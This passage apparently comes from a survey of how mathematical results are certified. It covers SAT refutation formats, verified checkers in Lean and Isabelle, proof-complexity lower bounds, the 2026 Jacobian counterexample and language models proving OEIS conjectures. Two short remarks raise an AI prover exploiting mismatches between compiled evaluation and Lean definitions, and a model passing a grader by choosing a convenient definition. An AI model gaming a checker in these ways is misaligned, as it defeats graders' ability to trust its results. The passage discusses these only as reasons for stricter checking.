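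A certificate of non-isomorphism is sound only if isomorphic graphs always have the same canonical form. This is the harder half of the theorem, because the proof must show that the colouring, the choice of group and the score never depend on how the nodes were originally numbered. The other half is easier, since two graphs with the same canonical form are both renumberings of that form and are therefore isomorphic.

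The certificates may also be long. Without pruning, the search tree for a graph with n nodes can have n! leaves. Neuen and Schweitzer proved in 2018 that for some graphs, such trees stay exponentially large even after pruning by scores and symmetries. When Banković and colleagues published their work, it was still unknown whether some other format always allows certificates of polynomial size.

If the checker may ask questions, however, there is a short proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson described one in the 1980s. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its nodes and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all 20 of 20 rounds. But a record of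 the exchange cannot convince anyone else, because they cannot know whether the prover saw the checker's choices in advance.

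## Unsatisfiable formulas: machine-generated refutations of terabyte size

Refutations of logical formulas apply to many kinds of problem, whereas each certificate described so far serves only one. Almost any question about finitely many yes-or-no choices can be written as a formula, from the correctness of a circuit to the colouring of a graph. The checker needs only a few simple rules, but a refutation can take up hundreds of terabytes.

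### Clauses and resolution

A formula here is a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. A satisfying assignment makes each variable true or false so that every clause contains a true literal. SAT solvers are programs that search for such assignments. If a solver finds one, it serves as a short certificate that the formula is satisfiable. If none exists, the solver can output a refutation, which is a derivation of a contradiction from the clauses.

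Take four clauses on two variables:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The resolution rule derives A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x. It is sound because x can make only one of the two clauses true, so the other needs a true literal in A or B. Three steps refute the formula:

- Clauses 1 and 2 give x.
- Clauses 3 and 4 give ¬x.
- x and ¬x give the empty clause, which has no literals and therefore cannot be true.

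### What DRAT and LRAT record

Modern solvers usually list the clauses they have learned rather than individual resolution steps, and leave the checker to confirm each clause by unit propagation. The checker assumes that every literal in the new clause is false, then looks for an earlier clause with only one literal that can still be true. That literal must be true, which may force others. If some clause ends up with no literal that can be true, the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

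DRAT, for years the standard format, records little more than the new clauses. With x numbered 1 and y numbered 2, a DRAT refutation of the example is

```
1 0
0
```

Each line lists a clause's literals and ends with 0, so the first line adds x and the second adds the empty clause. To confirm the first line, the checker sets x to false and finds that clause 1 forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. In a large formula, checking a single new clause may require thousands of forced values. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, identify the search for these values as the most time-consuming part of checking.

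Their format, LRAT, removes the search by numbering the clauses and adding hints. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a work on verified checkers built by AI agents, uses the same four clauses as its example. In LRAT the refutation is

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line means "clause 5 is x; use clauses 1 and 2". The second means "clause 6 is empty; use clauses 5, 3 and 4". Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. The checker looks up the named clauses in order. A wrong hint can only make it reject the proof.

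Both formats also allow the solver to delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory. Deletions need no check, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The letters RAT in both names refer to a rule that can add a clause C even if it does not follow from the existing clauses. C must contain a literal x such that, for every clause D containing ¬x, unit propagation confirms that the formula implies the clause made of C and the rest of D. The rule preserves satisfiability. If an assignment satisfies the formula but not C, the rest of each such D contains a true literal, so changing x to true satisfies C and breaks no other clause. With this rule, a solver can introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, or use a symmetry to skip half of the cases.

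At first, a separate program had to convert DRAT into LRAT. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that this converter need not be trusted, and might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one. The solver CaDiCaL now writes LRAT directly. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking CaDiCaL's output takes less time than solving.

### Pythagorean triples: almost 200 terabytes

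Three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c² form a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether one can split the positive whole numbers into two parts so that neither contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for those from 1 to 7,825.

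The encoding has one variable xᵢ for each number i, which is true if i is in the first part. Each triple adds two clauses, xₐ ∨ x_b ∨ x_c and ¬xₐ ∨ ¬x_b ∨ ¬x_c, which prevent its three numbers from all being in the same part. A 19-line C program generates the formula. A computer can check a suitable split of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, but for 7,825 the solver has to refute the formula.

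Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases, each fixing which part certain numbers belong to, and then divided those cases again. The splitting took 21,900 processor-hours and the solving 13,200, which together came to about two days on 800 cores. They had first estimated 300,000 hours and reduced this by tuning how the program chose the numbers to split on.

The search also turned up a reason why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since

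5180² + 5865² = 625² + 7800² = 7825²,

7,825 fits in neither part. This explanation takes two lines, but the claim about every valid split rests on the enormous case analysis.

The refutation took up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT, and 14 after compression, which was still too much to share. Heule and colleagues instead published 68 gigabytes of data describing the case splits. Anyone could use this data to regenerate the refutation in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. Szeider reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) that the link to the archive was dead by August 2026.

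A separate team repeated the computation with a checker that had been proved correct in Coq. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports 508 processor-days for solving, 871 for adding hints and 2,608 for checking. The hints increased the evidence from 175 to 389 terabytes. The check did not establish that the formula expressed the problem correctly, but members of the team later verified the encoding in Coq too.

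### The empty hexagon: proving the encoding in Lean

Unlike the Pythagorean encoding, the encoding in *Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024) is too complex to check by eye. The paper uses a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Because points have real coordinates, Heule and Scheucher first had to turn the problem into a finite one.

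Their formula records only whether the path through each triple of points turns left or right, which is enough to determine whether the points contain an empty hexagon. Further arguments justify sorting the points from left to right, removing symmetries and looking at only a few triangles in each hexagon. Heule and Scheucher had sketched these arguments and left gaps.

In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) used Lean to fill the gaps. They proved that the theorem holds if the formula for 30 points is unsatisfiable, and they defined hexagons using Mathlib's standard notion of a convex hull. The converse is unnecessary and may be false, since some patterns of turns do not correspond to any real set of points. The work took about 300 hours and 4,700 lines. They found a small error in the symmetry argument and a misprinted condition,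 but the original code was correct.

The team then solved Lean's version of the formula in 312,418 cases, which took 25,876.5 processor-hours. The verified checker `cake_lpr` checked each LRAT refutation as the solver produced it, so nobody had to store the files. The formalisation removed the need to trust the geometric argument, but the Lean proof takes the formula's unsatisfiability as an axiom, so a reader still has to trust that `cake_lpr` checked the same formula.

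Subercaseaux and colleagues also adapted the encoding to a related theorem, that any 17 points with no three on a line include the corners of a convex hexagon, which may have other points inside. The team member who made the change did not understand that part of the proof and relied on Lean's kernel to catch mistakes.

### Verified checkers and `bv_decide`

Lean's own distribution includes an LRAT checker with a proof of soundness. Its main user is `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about numbers with a fixed count of binary digits:

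```
example (a b : BitVec 64) :
    (a &&& b) + (a ^^^ b) = a ||| b := by
  bv_decide
```

The three symbols stand for bitwise "and", "exclusive or" and "or". There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, too many to test. The tactic builds a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some pair makes the two sides differ, and uses CaDiCaL to produce an LRAT refutation. The tactic then runs the verified checker on the refutation and obtains a proof of the statement by reflection, as Coq did for prime numbers.

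Running the checker in the kernel would be slow, so `bv_decide` runs it as compiled code and records the result as an axiom. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026), a hardware project that uses the tactic, explains that the SAT solver remains untrusted, but the trusted base now includes Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool for certificates that count satisfying assignments, relies on the same components and lists them more fully. They include the runtime system, the GMP arithmetic library and some fast replacements for library functions that nobody has proved equivalent to the originals.

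A learned prover could exploit any case in which compiled code behaves differently from its definition in Lean. Some projects therefore forbid compiled evaluation. For example, *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026) checks a number-theoretic conjecture up to $10^{14}$ using only the kernel and the three standard axioms. A grader that permits only those axioms will reject proofs by `bv_decide`, even correct ones.

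Szeider compared several checkers on a 276-megabyte certificate for a problem about colouring graphs:

| Checker | Proof of correctness | Processor time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lrat_isa` | Isabelle | 0.72 s | verdict |
| `lrat-check` | none | 2.77 s | verdict |
| `cake_lpr` | HOL4 | 8.26 s | verdict |
| Lean's checker, through Szeider's tool | Lean | 10.8 s | theorem |

The first and last have an advantage because they read a compact binary version of the file. Even so, proving a checker correct evidently does not make it slow. Lean takes about 15 times as long as `lrat_isa`, but its output is a theorem about a named formula, which other Lean proofs can use. The verdict of `cake_lpr` is more trustworthy than Lean's compiled evaluation because the compiler used for `cake_lpr` is verified. But if someone adds that verdict to Lean as an axiom, the code connecting `cake_lpr` to Lean is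 unproved.

Mathlib has another command, `lrat_proof`, which turns every step of the refutation into a proof step for the kernel. It adds nothing to the trusted base, but in Szeider's tests it ran out of memory on a certificate of only 63 megabytes.

### Streaming refutations into Lean

Szeider's tool `lrat-catcher` feeds a refutation to Lean's checker while the solver is still writing it. The soundness theorem covers every possible stream, including corrupted or malicious ones. Szeider tested this by damaging certificates in 13 ways, such as changing one hint, swapping two parts or cutting off the end. None of the damaged certificates produced a theorem.

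Szeider's most demanding complete example concerns red and blue colourings of the numbers from 1 to n. The smallest n for which every colouring contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones is 312. A single Lean theorem combines the encoding, the proof that it is correct and the refutation, which closes the gap that remained in the hexagon proof. Solving took 4,045 processor-hours, and importing the result took another 1,087. Szeider did not keep the certificates, which totalled 25.9 terabytes, so repeating the check requires solving the problem again.

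The theorem depends on 914,425 axioms about compiled evaluations, in addition to the standard three. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each is only the claim that one particular run of the checker returned "true", and all of them depend on the same compiler and runtime.

Such axioms can contradict each other, as they did in the hexagon computation. Szeider solved that problem again and passed 174 terabytes of certificates through Lean without a failure. But an early version of the tool gave all the incoming streams the same name, so its axioms described refutations of different cases as a single stream. Lean can prove anything from contradictory axioms, so Szeider does not claim the combined theorem. Correcting the error would require solving all the cases again.

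### When resolution needs exponential size

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave a general definition of a proof system in 1979. It concerns tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so refutations count as proofs. As *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) states the definition, a proof system is

a polynomial-time function f from strings onto the set of tautologies.

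If a string is a valid proof of a formula, f returns that formula. For any other string, it can return a fixed tautology. The system is sound because f returns only tautologies, and complete because it returns every tautology for at least one string. The checking time is polynomial in the length of the proof, which may be far longer than the formula. Lean also fits the definition if the length of a proof includes the steps the kernel takes to check it.

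The length of the shortest proofs depends on the proof system. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The variable p_{ij} means that pigeon i is in hole j. For every pigeon, one clause requires it to be in some hole. For every hole and every pair of pigeons, another clause rules out both being in that hole. With 10 pigeons and 9 holes, there are 415 clauses.

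Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formulas has length at least 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0 and all large n. A simple case analysis, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, is therefore almost the best possible, according to *$P \ne NP$, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*. Unit propagation steps do not avoid this exponential growth, because each one expands into a fairly short chain of resolution steps. In Szeider's tests, the certificate for 10 pigeons that used only unit propagation steps was 63.4 megabytes.

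The short proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Take away the last pigeon, and if another pigeon is in the last hole, move it to the hole that has become free. Now n pigeons have separate holes among the first n − 1. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is impossible. To express the move, the proof needs new variables:

q_{ij} = p_{ij} ∨ (p_{in} ∧ p_{n+1,j}).

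Pigeon i is now in hole j if it was there before, or if it was in hole n and the last pigeon was in hole j. Resolution cannot introduce such abbreviations. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) credits Cook and Reckhow with showing that Extended Frege, a system that can introduce them, has polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

Lean can prove the principle for every n at once, using a theorem from Mathlib:

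```
example (n : ℕ) (f : Fin (n + 1) → Fin n) :
    ∃ i j, i ≠ j ∧ f i = f j :=
  Fintype.exists_ne_map_eq_of_card_lt f (by simp)
```

Haken's theorem is the clearest mathematical argument for general formats, and it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. If a format allows only resolution, some claims have no proof of practical size, however good the solver or well trained the model, but a richer system can prove them in a few lines.

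Formats less general than Lean can also escape this bound. DRAT can introduce abbreviations through its RAT rule, and Heule and colleagues note that this makes it as powerful as resolution with abbreviations, up to a polynomial change in size. Farkas multipliers also work if one writes the conditions as inequalities. Each of the 10 pigeons gives a sum of at least 1, and each of the 9 holes gives a sum of at most 1. Setting all 19 multipliers to 1 gives 10 ≤ 9. But somebody has to choose the right inequalities or abbreviations, and solvers often fail to find them.

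Richer systems probably have hard formulas too. Cook and Reckhow proved that a proof system with polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. It can be hard to tell whether a particular theorem needs a long proof. Heule and colleagues asked whether the Pythagorean result has a human-readable proof or whether their gigantic case distinction is the best there is.

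### Interactive certification

Cook and Reckhow's theorem applies to evidence that a prover writes down in full. A checker that sends random queries can sometimes work with much less evidence. In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) built such a checker for model checking, which decides whether a finite system has a given property, for example that every starting state can reach a safe state.

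The solver represents sets of states as Boolean functions, which can become very large. The prover sends the checker a list of the operations it performed on these functions, but not the functions themselves. The checker treats each function as a polynomial over the integers modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. It repeatedly queries the prover for the polynomials' values at random points and tests whether the answers are consistent.

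For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "exclusive or" becomes x + y − 2xy. The two functions agree on three of the four true-or-false inputs, so a test on a random input would usually miss the difference. The polynomials differ by xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. At a random point modulo p, the chance that either is zero is less than one in 10¹⁸.

In the experiments, the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million for the whole procedure. The prover had up to 15 minutes per problem, and the checker took at most 3.6 seconds. iSMC was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that provides no such guarantee. The list of operations can grow exponentially in the worst case, though it is usually far shorter than the computation.

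As with the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs, a record of the conversation convinces nobody else, so a second user has to question the prover themselves.

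## The Jacobian conjecture: a counterexample short enough to check by hand

A SAT solver can need terabytes of evidence for a single claim. The evidence that refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 fits in a social media post. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn n complex numbers into n others using only polynomials. The partial derivatives of such a map F form an n × n matrix, and its determinant, det DF, describes how F stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that

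if det DF is the same non-zero number everywhere in Cⁿ, then F has an inverse that is also a polynomial map.

For example, F(x, y) = (x + y², y) has Jacobian determinant 1, and its inverse is (x − y², y). The conjecture is trivial in one variable because a polynomial with a nonzero constant derivative is linear.

A non-zero determinant guarantees that F sends two different points to different places if they are close enough together. The conjecture extends this to points that are far apart. Without the restriction to polynomials, counterexamples are easy to find. For example, the map (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ) has determinant 1 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to (1, 0).

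Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general case in 1939. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. The article also quotes a Math Stack Exchange user who said in 2017 that some smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample.

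### The post on X

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample to the conjecture in three variables. The formula is 216 characters long, according to NDTV. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, in which Alpöge thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final.

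That remark is a rough clue to how long the search took. Alpöge did not publish the prompt or the model's reasoning with the map, and he did not say in the post how many attempts failed or how much he guided the model. The total effort needed to produce this certificate is therefore unknown.

*How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a post by an outsider, gives a prompt for getting Fable to find the map again. The prompt's hints include working with three variables, looking for a map that sends three points to the same point, and building it from two simpler maps whose determinants cancel. Someone who already knew the answer chose these hints, so the prompt is poor evidence of how hard the original search was.

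### Checking the map by hand

The map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term except z vanishes, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, which gives

- A = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- B = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
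- C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of both x and y leaves A unchanged and reverses the signs of B and C. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) therefore also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse because three different points map to (−1/4, 0, 0).

One can find the determinant by writing out the nine derivatives and expanding, but two abbreviations make the work much shorter. Let u = 1 + xy and r = x/u, leaving aside for now the points where u = 0. Then

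B = y + 3rA and C = 2r − r²y − r³A.

The first equation follows directly from the definitions. For the second, write p for xy. After substituting for r and A and cancelling common terms, what remains to check is that

2(1 + p) − p − p²(4 + 3p) = (2 − 3p)(1 + p)²,

and both sides expand to 2 + p − 4p² − 3p³.

The map therefore splits into two steps, from (x, y, z) to (r, y, A) and from there to (A, B, C), and its determinant is the product of theirs. In the first step, y stays the same and r does not depend on z, so the determinant is the derivative of r with respect to x times the derivative of A with respect to z. These are 1/u² and u³, and their product is u. The derivatives for the second step are

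| | by r | by y | by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3A | 1 | 3r |
| C | 2 − 2ry − 3r²A | −r² | −r³ |

Expanding along the top row gives −3r²A − (2 − 2ry − 3r²A) = −2(1 − ry). Since 1 − ry = 1 − xy/u = 1/u, this is −2/u, and the whole determinant is u · (−2/u) = −2.

The determinant also equals −2 where u = 0, because it is a polynomial in x, y and z, and a polynomial that is constant wherever u ≠ 0 has the same value everywhere.

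The three points are not necessary either. If F had a polynomial inverse, then replacing x, y and z by A, B and C would be a reversible substitution on polynomials. A polynomial that cannot be factored still cannot be factored after such a substitution, but this one turns x into A, which has the factor 1 + xy. This argument requires some algebra, whereas checking the points requires only arithmetic with fractions.

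### Computer algebra and proof assistants

A reader who checks the map by hand needs to trust only their own algebra and the short argument that a map that sends two points to the same place has no inverse. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does the same calculation in a few lines of Mathematica. Using a computer algebra system avoids hand-calculation errors but relies on a large program whose code most users cannot inspect. Mathematica has made elementary mistakes before. Version 4.2, for example, mishandled two contradictory constraints. For a calculation this small, repeating it in an unrelated system removes most of that worry.

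The result reached Lean within hours. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that someone had already checked it there by the time he woke up in London the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In Lean, it takes only a few lines to show that two of the points have the same image. Here `g` is an expression that A and B share, since A = (1 + xy)g and B = y + 3xg:

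```
def g (x y z : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  z * (1 + x*y)^2 + y^2 * (3*x*y + 4)

def F (x y z : ℚ) : ℚ × ℚ × ℚ :=
  ((1 + x*y) * g x y z,
   y + 3*x * g x y z,
   x * (2 - 3*x*y - x^2*z))

example : F 1 (-3/2) (13/2) = F 0 0 (-1/4) := by
  norm_num [F, g]
```

This is only arithmetic with fractions. To refute the conjecture itself, a formal proof also has to define polynomial maps, their derivatives and polynomial inverses.

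Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample in Isabelle within about a day of the post, and describe the work in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They build polynomials from constants, variables, sums, products and powers, and define differentiation by the usual rules. They then prove that these formal derivatives agree with those of complex analysis, that the determinant is −2 and that the three points have the same image. Multiplying the first output by −1/2 makes the determinant 1, which also refutes a stricter version of the conjecture. They used AI assistance to write the proofs, but this matters little because Isabelle checks them. They also cite two Lean repositories from the same day.

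For a certificate this short, a proof assistant adds very little confidence in the arithmetic, and it requires more trust than the hand calculation because the reader must rely on a kernel and a set of definitions. It is mainly useful for connecting the arithmetic to an exact statement of the conjecture and for extending the result. The Isabelle theorem holds over every field of characteristic zero, including the rational, real and complex numbers. More than a third of the document extends the three-variable counterexample to higher dimensions. Any number of variables that the map leaves unchanged can be added without changing the determinant, which is obvious on paper but takes several pages in Isabelle.

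Formal statements also help anyone who has to grade many answers without reading them. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,615 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,029 were open research conjectures. Someone other than the prover writes the statements, so a model cannot pass by choosing a definition that makes its task easier.

### The two-variable case

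The conjecture is a claim about all polynomial maps, so a single map can certify that it is false. If it had been true, proving it would have required a general argument, on paper or in Lean.

The conjecture remains open for two variables, as noted in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), which also restates Alpöge's map. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao 2026, revised in November) constructs further counterexamples, but only with three or more variables. One can always add a variable to a counterexample, but there is no general way to remove one. Stepan Orevkov had already proved that a two-variable counterexample could not be three-to-one, as Alpöge's is. By 2025, computer-assisted arguments had confirmed the two-variable conjecture for polynomials of degree up to 104, but raising this limit step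 by step can never cover every degree.

Some refutations also need a general proof. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture limits how fast this number grows with n, so no single arrangement of points can contradict it. A refutation has to cover an infinite family of arrangements and prove that the number of pairs grows faster than the conjecture allows.

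### Certain but unexplained

Mathew told Roytburg that one can check that the counterexample is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." It is easy to verify that the determinant is −2 but hard to explain why. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) calculates that the determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables could have as many as 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must vanish. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. He concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map.

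Tao's explanation, which builds on earlier geometric ones, starts by multiplying polynomials. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, apart from rescaling, depending on which factor stands alone. Multiplication therefore sends three different linear-quadratic pairs to the same cubic.

The same structure is visible in the equations above. Substituting y = B − 3rA into the formula for C gives

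2Ar³ − Br² + 2r − C = 0.

The map's output gives the coefficients of a cubic equation, and r is one of its roots. For the output (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation is −r³/2 + 2r = 0, with roots 0, −2 and 2, one for each of the three points. Once r is known, y = B − 3rA, and x and z can then be found.

This also explains why the map never merges nearby points. For that to happen, two roots of the cubic would have to come together, and the derivative of the cubic would be zero there. But the derivative is 6Ar² − 2Br + 2, which equals 2(1 − ry), or 2/u, and this is never zero. (If u = 0, r is infinite, and the same reasoning works with 1/r.)

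The remaining difficulty is that the pairs of linear and quadratic polynomials must form a copy of C³. On his blog, What's new, Tao describes them by five coefficients that satisfy two equations,

a²e − abd + cb² = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

If a is not zero, the equations can be solved for d and e, leaving a, b and c free. If a = 0, the equations reduce to cb² = 1 and bc = 1, whose only solution is b = c = 1, with d and e free. Tao calls this a key miracle. He then finds three polynomial coordinates that cover both cases, and in these coordinates multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes. The construction depends on choosing the second equation well, and Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this choice works.

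*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gives an explanation of the counterexample without coordinates. It reports that Andy Jiang had described the geometry within a day of the announcement, also with the help of AI. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen account for which products of x, y and z appear in the formula, but not for their coefficients.

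Understanding the map also produced new results. Gao credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and David Speyer with a geometric account three days later, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. The resulting construction gives counterexamples in every dimension above two and can send as many points as desired to a single point. People needed only days to explain a result they could already verify, partly because the evidence was one line of algebra, whereas a proof of many thousands of lines gives them much more to work through.

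Mathematicians disagreed about how much the counterexample was worth. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Abhishek Saha called the conjecture probably the biggest that AI had played a significant role in resolving. Andrew Blumberg thought the counterexample mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials." He compared it to a stone tablet announcing that cancer can be cured, which would be of little use without the reason. Before the result, the mathematician Daniel Litt had told Epoch AI that he expected AI might settle "mildly interesting conjectures" within a year, meaning ones that someone had stated in print and, ideally, thought about for at least a few hours. The Jacobian conjecture was well beyond that standard, since mathematicians had spent decades on it.

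## Conjectures from the integer-sequence encyclopedia: language models writing Lean proofs

Most open conjectures are less famous than the Jacobian conjecture, and many could not be settled by a single formula. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains thousands of such conjectures. Neil Sloane started it in 1964, and by October 2025 it had more than 12,000 citations, according to *Sequencelib* (2026). An entry lists the first terms of a sequence, and contributors often add patterns they have noticed but cannot prove.

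Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, gave 492 of these conjectures to general-purpose language models and accepted only Lean proofs. The best model on the full set, Claude Opus 4.8, settled 147 of them. Earlier collections of open problems asked for an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski objects that most research mathematics doesn't fit this format and that each problem needs a new checker. One such collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. In July 2026 it withdrew two problems because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In Lean, a model can prove either the conjecture or its negation, and the same kernel checks both.

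### Choosing and translating the conjectures

The Lean statements came from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team began with 2,649 open conjectures and used the language model Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proving. A Gemini-based program then translated them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons. To guard against mistranslation, the team's own prover first had to prove "test lemmas", which confirm that the sequence defined in Lean begins with the right terms.

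The choice of conjectures limits what can be concluded from the success rates. One prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% concern sequences whose entries list no links or references. Adamczewski thinks most had probably received little attention. A 30% success rate on conjectures that a model picked as promising is little evidence of how models would perform on problems that experts have spent years on.

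### From conjecture to accepted proof

One of Sun's conjectures, from 2015, concerns sums over the divisors d of a number n:

S(n) = sum of 1/(d + k)ˢ over all d that divide n.

For k = s = 1 and n = 3, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Sun conjectured that for any fixed positive k and s, these sums are never integers and no two values of n give the same fractional part. To refute the conjecture, it is enough to refute the claim about fractional parts. In Lean, that refutation could have the statement

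```
def S (k s n : ℕ) : ℚ :=
  ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, 1 / ((d : ℚ) + k) ^ s

theorem sun_false : ¬ ∀ k s m n : ℕ,
    0 < k → 0 < s → 0 < m → 0 < n →
    Int.fract (S k s m) = Int.fract (S k s n) → m = n
```

where `Int.fract` is the fractional part. The accepted proof takes k = 31, s = 1 and the numbers 5 and 1829. The divisors of 5 are 1 and 5, and those of 1829 are 1, 31, 59 and 1829, so the two sums are

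- 1/32 + 1/36 = 17/288
- 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860 = 17/288.

They agree because 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860 = (90 + 62 + 3)/5580 = 155/5580 = 1/36. For the statement above, a Lean proof can assume the conjecture, apply it to these numbers, list the divisors and add the fractions. The conjecture then implies 5 = 1829, a contradiction. The run that found this counterexample cost $25, and a reader can check it by hand in a minute.

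Other conjectures need an argument. In 2025 Bryle Morga considered a sequence a(n) defined by two linked recurrences, with the prime factors of each term listed from smallest to largest, including repetitions. Morga conjectured that for each k ≥ 2, the k-th factor in the list eventually repeats in a fixed cycle as n grows. The accepted proof, from a run that cost $6, shows by induction that 2ⁿ⁻⁴ divides a(n), and uses remainders modulo 5 and 7 to show that a(n) is never zero. The first k prime factors are therefore all 2 from n = k + 4 onwards, so the cycle is just the number 2 repeated. The argument is short, but no amount of computed data could have established the result.

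### Counterexamples and general arguments

Adamczewski lists the 100 costliest of the 153 conjectures that either of two Claude models resolved, with a summary of each proof by GPT-5.6 Sol. Going by these summaries, they divide as follows:

| What the Lean proof establishes | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| False, because of one explicit counterexample | 21 |
| False, by a general argument | 3 |
| True, and about finitely many values or a single identity | 6 |
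| True for infinitely many cases | 68 |
| True only because the translation made it trivial | 2 |

The list leaves out the 53 cheapest results, so the proportions may differ for the whole set. Still, at least two thirds of these results could not be certified by a finite list of instances. Typical examples are Peter Bala's conjectures that a(npʳ) and a(npʳ⁻¹) leave the same remainder modulo p³ʳ, for all primes p ≥ 5 and all positive n and r. One of them cost $130, the most of any result on the list.

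The 21 counterexamples are closer to certificates, though some take more checking than Sun's. For example, Felix Fröhlich had conjectured that 2 · 100,943 · 3ᵐ − 1 is never prime for m ≥ 1. The Lean proof shows that m = 39,101 gives a prime of 18,662 digits. It uses a relative of Pratt's method that uses the factors of N + 1 instead of N − 1, and the formula makes those factors obvious.

Another refutation depends on showing that a certain 22-digit number k is a Sierpiński number, which means that k · 2ᵐ + 1 is composite for every positive m. A short certificate covers these infinitely many exponents. For each m, at least one of eight listed primes divides k · 2ᵐ + 1, and the pattern of divisibility repeats every 96 exponents.

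When a proof needed a large computation, the models sometimes wrote a special-purpose checker inside Lean. For example, a model refuted a conjecture about counts of primes by defining a fast sieve, proving it correct and then running it. This is reflection, as in the Coq work on prime numbers, except that the model wrote the checker for a single use.

### What the proofs cost

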